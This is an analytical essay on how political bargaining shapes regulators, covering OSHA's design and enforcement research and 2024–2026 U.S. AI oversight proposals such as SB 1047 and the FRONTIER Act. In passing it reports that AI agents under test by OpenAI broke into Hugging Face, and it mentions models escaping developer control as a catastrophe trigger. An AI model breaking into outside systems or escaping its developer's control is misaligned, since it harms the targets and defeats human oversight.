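Compared with a similar agency that has a single head, a commission with neither fixed terms nor a party limit lasts about half as long, and a commission with both lasts about two and a half times as long. The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain and passes only a lenient test of significance. Lewis also found that the risk of an agency ending rose by about 65 percent when a new party took the White House, so founders have reason to fear the next election.

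This supports the idea that structures last, but it doesn't show how well the agencies worked, since an agency can do a poor job for fifty years. Lewis thinks insulated agencies survive because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, but he had no measure of their policies and had to assume this. Some of the closures he counted were victories for an agency's supporters. For example, the government closed four narcotics agencies to create the Drug Enforcement Administration, which was stronger than any of them.

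Lewis does give one example of a politician who regretted a structure he had supported. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president he found transport policy incoherent and came to favor a single department.

Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, studied when Congress chooses a fragmented structure, using laws passed between 1947 and 2008. Their fragmentation index, explained in Farhang (2021), *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, rises with the number of officials and bodies a law empowers, the number of separate agencies among them, and the number of times the law gives several of them the same job. Scores were markedly higher when one party held the White House and the other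 held at least part of Congress. They were also higher when the majority party was less sure of keeping its majority.

The 1970 safety law fits the main pattern, because a Democratic Congress wrote it and a Republican president signed it. The Mine Act of 1977 fits less well, because Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House and still gave the job of judging cases to a separate commission.

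The finding about insecure majorities tests the role of political uncertainty. The finding about divided government is harder to classify. A president might demand a separate board in return for signing the bill, which would be compromise in Moe's sense. But a majority might also split authority to stop a president it distrusts from controlling the program. Farhang and Yaver prefer the second explanation, but a correlation cannot rule out the first.

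B. Dan Wood and John Bohte (2004), in *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, came somewhat closer to addressing compromise. They studied agencies Congress created over more than a century and found that the designs varied with political conflict as well as with turnover in office. But they too treated structure mainly as a way for the winning coalition to make later interference harder, and the losers' demands are not central to their theory.

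None of these studies tested the effect of compromise directly. A direct test would estimate how many opponents' votes each bill's sponsors needed, then check whether the bills that needed more of them ended up with more appeal rights, required findings and outside reviewers. Without such a test, the evidence for the compromise half of Moe's theory, which OSHA is supposed to illustrate, is still mostly case histories.

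None of them measured performance either. Farhang says the net effects of fragmentation on policy are difficult to assess, "probably intractably so". Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova have measured its effect on companies. They used software to sort the Federal Register, the government's daily record of its rules and notices, into 100 topics for the years 1994 to 2019, and scored each topic by how widely agencies shared it. Firms whose business involved the more fragmented topics had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation* (2025). The main reason was inconsistency between agencies. Having several regulators cover one subject is different from giving one regulator a separate judge. Still, an industry that asks Congress to divide up its regulator may end up hurting itself.

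### Do OSHA's inspections prevent injuries?

Because no common scale exists for all agencies, the next best option is to study one closely. OSHA has an outcome that researchers can count, and they have argued about it since the 1970s.

The early results were mixed. According to *Liberalism at Work*, one economist found that inspections lowered injury rates at small firms in 1973 but not in 1974. Another found no effect between 1976 and 1978. A study of one state found that injuries fell more often at inspected firms. Levin, in *Politics and Polarity*, wrote in 1979 that the most thorough study to date put the total reduction in job injuries at no more than 5 percent. National figures could not establish OSHA's effect, because injuries rise in a boom, when firms hire inexperienced workers, and fall in a recession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also changed its definitions in 1971, just as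 OSHA was starting.

Comparing inspected workplaces with others can also mislead, because OSHA often inspects after an accident or a complaint. A plant that has just had an unusually bad year for injuries will probably have a better one next year even without an inspection, which makes inspections look more effective than they are. Dangerous plants also attract more inspections and keep having more injuries than safe ones, which has the opposite effect.

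David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided both problems in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California, which runs its own safety program, had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the state had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no evidence of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. The large fall in costs suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, and not just the result of employers pressuring workers not to report injuries after an inspection. Small injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would not cut costs much.

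Federal inspections seem to have a similar effect. OSHA used to target workplaces whose past injury rates exceeded a cutoff, and Ling Li and Perry Singleton (2019) compared workplaces just above and just below it. Inspections reduced injuries that kept people off work or on restricted duties, but only in the following year. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal program that had assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction, and that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many by choosing its targets better.

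Publicity may improve compliance more than inspections do. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about large penalties, generally those above $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared the effects of penalties just above and just below the cutoff, since those cases should otherwise be similar. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same sector had 73 percent fewer violations, and also fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

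An inspection therefore makes a workplace safer, even though the fines are modest and the employer can contest them. Yet OSHA's effect on the country as a whole has been hard to detect. Both can be true because inspectors reach few workplaces. Suppose they reach 4 percent a year, roughly the most that federal and state inspectors together managed in the period *Liberalism at Work* covers. They never visit the same workplace twice in five years, and each visit cuts injuries by 9 percent for five years. After five years, a fifth of workplaces are 9 percent safer, so total injuries are about 1.8 percent lower (0.04 × 5 × 0.09). A single recession could hide a change that small. The real effect could be larger, because the calculation leaves out employers who improve for fear of a visit and doesn't account for inspectors favoring dangerous workplaces.

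The California result makes it harder to blame OSHA's weak performance on the split between the agency and its review commission. California divides the work more than Congress did, with one body to inspect, an appeals board to judge contested citations, and another board to write the standards. Business wanted a similar arrangement in 1970. Inspections in California still reduced injuries. The state's standards board also adopted an emergency rule on outdoor heat in 2005, nineteen years before federal OSHA proposed a heat rule.

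### Few inspectors and small fines

If inspections work but seldom happen, the obvious explanation is a lack of money. According to Levin, OSHA began with a budget of under $35 million and 400 inspectors for nearly 5 million worksites, or about one inspector for every 12,500. In 1980, the workplaces it inspected employed only 5 percent of the private-sector workers it could have reached.

Fines were also small. The Act capped the fine for a serious violation at $1,000, and the average between 1973 and 1985 was about $263. *Liberalism at Work* calculates that the average firm could expect to pay $7.08, or 34 cents per worker.

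An employer who thinks only about money will fix a hazard if

p × q × F > C,

where p is the chance of an inspection that year, q the chance that the inspector notices the hazard, F the fine and C the yearly cost of fixing it. For the company with the unguarded press, a guard costs $400 a week in lost production, or about $20,800 a year. With a 4 percent chance of an inspection, an inspector who misses nothing and the old maximum fine, the expected penalty is $40 a year. At the 2026 maximum of $16,550 it is still only about $660. (The company would also have to think about compensation for a worker who lost a hand, but Levin points out that compensation premiums averaged under 2 percent of payroll in 1977.)

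OSHA's low fines were part of its weak design, but its thin staffing was not, although both are usually presented as alternative explanations for its weak performance. Congress decides OSHA's budget every year, so a shortage of inspectors in 1985 was not part of the 1970 bargain. An agency's power to punish is as much a part of its structure as its right to inspect, and the statute limited OSHA's fines. Congress did not raise that limit until 1990.

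### Budgets, presidents and the unions

Business kept trying to change OSHA after 1970. Between 1971 and 1976, members of Congress introduced about a hundred bills a year that would have restricted the agency. All the substantive amendments failed. In 1978 the Senate passed one that might have exempted almost 70 percent of worksites, but Congress dropped it in the last days of the session. A 1980 amendment that would have exempted nearly 90 percent from enforcement also failed.

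Appropriations riders, which are conditions that Congress attaches to an agency's money, passed more easily than amendments because Congress has to pass spending bills every year. A 1976 rider barred OSHA from using its funds to inspect small farms, or to fine employers for fewer than eleven nonserious violations.

In 1981 Thorne Auchter, a construction executive whom President Reagan had chosen to run OSHA, exempted all but the most hazardous worksites in the most hazardous industries from routine inspection. Much the same policy had just failed in Congress, but Auchter needed no new law to adopt it. Follow-up inspections fell by more than three-quarters, and the share of inspections prompted by workers' complaints fell from about 32 percent to under 15 percent.

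OSHA had been stricter under Eula Bingham, the public health professor whom President Carter put in charge. It issued six major health standards in 1978, compared with four from 1971 to 1976. It made fewer inspections, but the average penalty per violation and the share of inspections that found something serious both quadrupled. The statute was the same under Ford, Carter and Reagan, so it cannot explain these swings by itself, but it allowed them by leaving OSHA under a single official whom the president can replace. The unions had got the department they wanted, but how friendly it was to them depended on elections. OSHA also had no permanent head for about 28 months of its first fifteen years, according to the list in Shapiro and McGarity.

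Bingham's term also suggests that a weakness in an agency's design can have no effect until the agency enforces more actively. When OSHA began to cite more serious violations, the share of inspections that employers contested more than doubled, and the review commission regularly cut the fines. Averaging over passive and active years would therefore understate how much the commission mattered when OSHA was active.

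In *Liberalism at Work*, Charles Noble gives more weight to the White House. In 1975 and 1976 OSHA tried to issue thirteen health standards, but the Ford administration required a detailed economic justification for each, and OSHA issued only the coke oven rule. Carter's economists also pressured the agency, which proposed no new health standards after January 1978. Under Reagan, OSHA dropped more than a hundred rule-making projects.

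White House reviewers had a great deal of room to reject OSHA's rules because estimates of a rule's benefits could vary widely. OSHA estimated that its rule on labels for dangerous chemicals would bring $5.2 billion in benefits for $2.6 billion in costs. The White House budget office put the benefits at about $65 million, one-eightieth as much. Vice President Bush's task force then had Kip Viscusi, an economist, make a third estimate. He put the benefits at $2.85 billion, just above the costs, and the rule went through.

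The budget office's reviewers did not always win, and businesses sometimes opposed them. When the office tried to let textile mills use dust masks instead of ventilation, larger companies that had already paid for ventilation wanted their competitors to have to buy it too. OSHA took their case to the budget director, who overruled his own staff.

Noble also thinks weak labor is an important part of the explanation. In *Liberalism at Work* he argues that employers' opposition was so effective, despite public support for safety regulation, because most American workers had no union, and the unions lobbied for particular standards without mobilizing workers or demanding a say in how employers ran their plants. Meanwhile, business built new organizations to represent it as a whole. This is plausible, but Noble has little evidence to separate the effect of labor's weakness from the effects of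 the recessions and the conservative turn of the same years.

His argument is also partly about design. He thinks Congress should have given power to workers inside each plant, for instance through safety committees, instead of to inspectors whom a president could call off. The unions did not press for this in 1970, so nobody bargained it away. Levin says union presidents were tired of members blaming them for trading away safety in wage talks, and saw a federal law as a way to get the subject off the bargaining table.

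### Rules aimed at the wrong hazards

A well-funded OSHA with a friendly president would still have prevented few injuries if its rules had little to do with how people get hurt. Levin's examples support Viscusi's complaint that the early standards were inept. The private groups that wrote them had never meant them to be binding. Some of the standards dealt with coat hooks on lavatory doors or the number of knotholes in a wooden ladder. Even perfect enforcement of OSHA's standards would have affected only about 25 percent of job injuries, according to the study Levin thought the most thorough.

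In 1978 OSHA repealed about a thousand of these provisions. Haste better explains the early mistakes, since the agency had four months to organize itself, but the bargain of 1970 also contributed. Levin says the Act required OSHA to adopt the private guidelines quickly partly because business groups wanted certainty about the rules. Those groups then had many silly rules to complain about, though there is no sign that they planned it.

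Where OSHA did write a strict new rule, conditions seem to have improved. Between 1973 and 1979, workers' exposure to asbestos fell significantly after OSHA had sharply lowered the limit. Exposure to lead, silica and trichloroethylene, which remained under the old limits, did not change. The comparison is rough because asbestos also had terrible publicity. Still, it suggests that slow rule-making harms workers' health, and the "substantial evidence" test of 1970 probably made rule-making slower.

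### An agency that chose to be even-handed

All these explanations treat OSHA as something other people acted on. The political scientist Gregory Huber (2007) argues in *The Craft of Bureaucratic Neutrality* that OSHA's leaders had a strategy of their own. Drawing on interviews with inspectors and supervisors, the agency's history and enforcement data, he claims that OSHA applied the law consistently across the country, despite strong local political pressure, because neutrality was useful to its leaders.

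Uniform enforcement, which Huber calls "strategic neutrality", might protect OSHA politically. If a regional office went easy on a state's largest employer and kept its inspection count up by visiting small firms with no allies in Congress, those firms would get members to take up their complaints, and the agency would have another scandal. If every office picks its targets by the same formula, OSHA can tell an angry senator that it used the formula to choose the factory. Common rules also let managers check what inspectors do unsupervised.

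Noble's account of an agency lurching from one policy to another is mostly compatible with Huber's. Noble compares administrations, while much of the consistency Huber emphasizes is between places. An agency can change its policy every four years and still apply each policy evenly in Ohio and Texas.

Huber's argument implies that an agency's performance depends partly on its leaders' choices as well as on its design. An agency with a weak structure and powerful enemies can still do steady work if its leaders choose a defensible way of doing it, much as lawsuits made the ban on job discrimination effective when the EEOC could not. But a cautious agency that wants to look neutral may avoid bold targeting, and Johnson, Levine and Toffel's estimate implies that better targeting would have brought large benefits.

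### What would separate design from the rest

A fair test would hold budgets, politics and industries constant and change only the agency's structure. The mine safety reforms are not quite such a test, because Congress changed the inspection rules, the penalties and the duty to repair all at once, and only for one industry.

The states are a better place to look, because about twenty of them run their own programs for private employers and they judge contests in different ways. California has an appeals board, while Virginia sends contested cases to the ordinary state courts. Comparing these states directly would not be enough, since a state with strong unions may choose a different structure and also have safer factories for other reasons. Alison Morantz (2009) compared state and federal enforcement in construction and found that state inspectors used penalties more sparingly. Her study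 concerns who enforces the law, so it does not isolate the effect of who judges the contests.

A change within one state would be more informative. In 2011 Washington State passed a law under which employers generally have to fix serious hazards while they appeal, unless they get a stay. A researcher could compare how much repair times changed there with how much they changed over the same years in a state that kept the old rule. Writing W and C for average repair times in Washington and the comparison state, the estimated effect is

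(W after − W before) − (C after − C before).

If repairs got 40 days faster in Washington and 10 days faster elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law would be 30 days. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

A study of how suspending the duty to repair during a contest affects safety should count days to repair rather than injuries. Suppose that inspectors reach 4 percent of workplaces, that one inspection in 19 leads to a contest, as in federal OSHA's recent figures, and that a contest cancels the inspection's entire 9 percent reduction in injuries for a year. Suspending the duty to repair would then add about 0.02 percent to total injuries (0.04 × 1/19 × 0.09), or two for every 10,000. No state's injury statistics are precise enough to detect that increase.

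The same figure suggests that the review commission accounts for very little of OSHA's direct failure to prevent injuries, although the threat of a contest may also weaken settlements that never reach a judge. Levin, who spent part of his career as the Labor Department's lawyer for OSHA appeals and had good reason to resent the commission, still called the fight over separating its powers "symbolic". The 1970 bargain's effects on rule-making and fines probably mattered more. The small number of inspections mattered most, and later presidents and Congresses are mainly responsible for that.

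## What bargaining has done to AI oversight proposals, 2024 to 2026

No federal statute has created an AI regulator, so nobody can measure how well one performs. But several AI oversight proposals were revised between 2024 and 2026, and their versions can be compared.

| Proposal | Earlier version | Later version | Who pressed for the change | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | No division, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway | Anthropic and other AI companies | A company's public letter and the sponsor's statement |
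| Executive order on advanced AI, May to June 2026 | Government access to new models for up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days | Technology executives and an adviser to the president | Press reports and the adviser's own posts |
| House bill, June to July 2026 | No state laws on developing AI models for three years; incident reports within 15 days | No new state duties on three subjects; incident reports within 72 hours | Advocacy groups and state legislators | Their public criticism and a sponsor's account |
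| The same bill, November 2026 | The July version | Stronger state laws survive; corrective orders and a new office | Its Democratic co-author, after her party won the House | Her own summary |

In the first two cases, technology companies wanted less oversight and got it. The House bill, however, mostly became stronger with each revision.

### The office that dropped out of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to review developers' certifications and issue guidance.

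In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop the division and limit the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. In August the committee removed the division and narrowed that power. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is better evidence than most of what survives from 1970, because the company publicly asked for a specific structural change, the committee made it within weeks, and the sponsor explained why.

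The bill's supporters had given up the division to satisfy companies and a committee, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Anthropic had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but other large companies still opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, an objection unrelated to the division. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires transparency and incident reports but creates no new regulator.

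The Appropriations Committee reviews what bills cost, and California was closing a large budget deficit that year, so some members may have cut the division to save money. That doesn't explain why the committee also limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurs, since keeping that power would have cost little.

### The president's order: from 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some officials then began to compare the oversight they had in mind to the FDA's approval of new drugs, calling it an "FDA for AI". The White House drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign it in late May, but canceled the event at short notice.

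Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" on the country's lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The draft had invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The reports of private lobbying are secondhand, but Sacks's remark makes it fairly clear that the draft's opponents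 wanted to avoid release delays.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* instead describes the shorter window as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, since the executives needed someone in the White House to agree with them. The bargain didn't depend on any senator's vote, so it looks more like the 1947 bargain over the CIA than the one over OSHA.

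The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Lennett found the same prohibition in the May draft, so the overnight campaign cannot have produced it, though industry may have won it earlier. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* nevertheless lists it among the signs that the final order was lighter than earlier drafts.

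The sixty lost days matter less than they seem to, because both numbers were maximums in a voluntary program. The order also gave companies considerable influence over which models count as covered. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework the order called for, so outsiders could not tell which models it applied to. He nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request, particularly when the limits on what officials may ask are unpublished.

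### A House bill that its critics improved

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but left laws on the use of AI in place.

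Criticism came quickly, much of it from people who wanted strong regulation. In a June 16 letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the tech industry would use the override to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An advocate quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

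Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It bars states only from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of the larger developers.

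The main evidence about who caused these changes is a press release from Trahan, which Capitol Releases reposted. She said the sponsors had taken seriously the criticisms from Public Knowledge, a technology policy consumer group, and had worked with it to address them. The group then endorsed the bill. A sponsor has reason to flatter a new supporter, but the critics had published their requests before the sponsors changed the text, and the changes match those requests.

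Moe's theory focuses on the concessions that opponents demand in return for their consent. Here people who wanted tough oversight could also withhold support, and a bill that needed Democratic votes had to satisfy some of them. They did not get everything they wanted, and in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

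### Who would run it, and whom it would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the program in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary for AI Security appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The program could not lose a quorum, because it would have no commission and its head would not need Senate confirmation. But the regulator would have no independence from a secretary whom the president can dismiss, and senators would have no chance to question the official before the appointment.

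Commerce promotes American business, so it could face the same conflict of interest that the Interior Department had in mine safety. Its record on chip exports has drawn criticism. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated a suspected smuggler for months until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

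There is no public evidence that industry asked for the program to be placed in the Commerce Department. A sound practical reason to put it there is that the department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already works on testing AI models.

The bill sets duties by tier, and each tier also has the duties of the one before it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
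| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual outside audit; register |
| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization for continuous assessment |

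Under the revenue conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, unless its affiliates had enough revenue to move it up. In that tier, it would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Such a laboratory may need an auditor most, since it has no customers who might notice a problem.

The computing threshold can change in only one direction, because the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After *t* years, a model as capable as today's smallest covered one needs

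C = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Developers could then train equally capable models at a ninth of the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not bring them into the program. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, wanted it to cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His concern for startups explains why the Under Secretary should be able to raise the threshold, but not why she could never lower it if small developers became dangerous.

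### Auditors who advise

The licensed organizations would do most of the detailed checking. A very large developer would hire one, give it access to staff and unredacted records, and receive a report at least every six months. If the report recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would have another seven to say whether it was good enough.

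A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or not answering. That part of the bill sets no fine for giving an answer that the auditor considers inadequate. The government could still fine the developer for breaking its own published framework.

The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If an auditor read this as a comparison of expected values, the test would be easy to pass. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion and the expected loss $1 billion, a fiftieth of the benefits. Few people would call that an acceptable level of safety. The company would also know much more about the benefits than the auditor could.

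Another provision gives auditors a reason to be candid. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, auditors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might attract good firms to the work, but it would remove another reason for them to be careful.

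### Emergency orders

The bill gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a present or impending danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would also have to involve something such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

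The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes how the orders would work. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

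The FRONTIER Act gives the government more power to stop work than the 1970 law gave OSHA, which has to ask a judge to stop work when danger is imminent. But a provisional and a final order together last 135 days, so keeping a model offline for a problem that took a year to fix would require three renewals, each with its own finding. If the Secretary missed a renewal, the company could resume work.

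There is a larger gap between an auditor's advice and a halt. A model could be inadequately protected for years without posing an imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary's emergency power would not apply. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

Companies have also proposed who may order a halt and who judges it. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model and judges of the district court in Washington would decide, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico. The FRONTIER Act gives the same court a role only after the Secretary has acted. Anthropic's version is closer to the arrangement that business won for OSHA in 1970. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*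 quotes the company as saying its bill "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". It also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, judging the bill as a whole, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

### Trahan's revisions of November 19

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed to add language on containing models to the bill and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

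On November 19 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary. It replaces the override with what she calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. It also adds a new office and corrective orders, which could fill some of the gap between an auditor's recommendation and an emergency halt. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

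Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She needed a Republican partner to get a bill considered while Republicans controlled the House, but from January she will not. Moe's theory would predict a stronger bill in that case.

The elections are not the only possible explanation, because the summer's incidents also gave legislators new reasons to want stronger powers, and one of Trahan's additions addresses a technical danger unrelated to who controls the House. Her summary is also only an offer from one of the bill's two authors. As of the end of November, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

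Under a federal floor, if a state required audits four times a year but set fines at a tenth of the federal level, courts would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises this problem. The bill could avoid much of the dispute by comparing laws one duty at a time.

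### Cost, competence and abuse

People who want a narrower AI regulator may still want an effective one. Their most serious worry is that the government will abuse its power. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and, in June, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. After the June suspension, even people who think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model might want that clause.

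People outside industry shared the worry. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the June executive order avoided the "deeply concerning implications" of mandatory licensing, and warned that the administration should not use the order to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who supports more federal scrutiny of AI, had a similar concern. Expiry dates and hearings address this concern well, but a threshold that officials can only raise does not, because a rule could allow changes in both directions and still require public comment and court review.

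Doubts about the government's competence could justify relying on private auditors, because it employs few people who can evaluate the most capable models. But those doubts don't explain the cut in the window from 90 days to 30 very well. An inexperienced agency would need more time with a model, and Sacks praised the shorter window because it would not delay releases.

The argument about cost mostly concerns state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from the group's president, Matt Schruers. Some states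 require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that companies would need to do so.

Schruers said the industry wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. That would give companies one strong standard, as long as the federal law was strict enough that states saw little need to add to it. The trade group's response to this proposal would suggest whether it mainly wants uniformity or a weaker standard.

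The White House's opposition to a Utah bill is harder to explain by cost. The bill, proposed by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Members of both parties supported the bill in a state House committee, where nobody voted against it, but it died in the state Senate. An official worried about the cost of a particular duty could have proposed a cheaper one. The administration may object to any state regulating AI developers. That position is consistent, but it leaves developers with few binding rules while Congress has passed none of its own.

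### The law and the votes in December 2026

Federal policy on the safety of the most advanced models still relies mainly on executive orders and voluntary commitments. At the White House in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An accord of this kind gives the government no way to act on the audit results.

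States have gone further, with California, New York and Illinois passing laws on the safety of advanced models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so even a Republican Senate rejected the broadest override of state laws that industry sought. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

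Members of Congress have proposed other agencies to oversee AI. Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing of models. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them, according to Lau and colleagues.

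When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, and a new House caucus on the subject is bipartisan. But legislators have not agreed on whether a federal law should override state ones, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

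## Would an AGI oversight body be weakened the same way?

A body that oversees AGI would need the power to inspect, restrict or stop the work, whether a company or the government was doing it. The United States has no such body, and nobody seems to have applied Moe's argument to one in print. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) may come closest, since it cites McCubbins, Noll and Weingast on how politicians use procedures to control agencies. But Moe objected that their account leaves out the losing side, which matters most here. Any forecast about an AGI body is therefore an inference from older agencies, and the forecasts here are mine, not Moe's.

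Judging by those agencies, a regulator will probably be weak when its supporters need its opponents' consent, its opponents are few and expert, and the public cares about its mandate but ignores its procedures.

### A private project under license

Suppose a bill in Congress would require a federal license to train AGI and create a board that could order a company to stop. Even with the new Democratic majorities, it would need votes from some Republican senators and probably President Trump's signature. The reported campaign against the May 2026 executive order suggests that AI developers can influence him.

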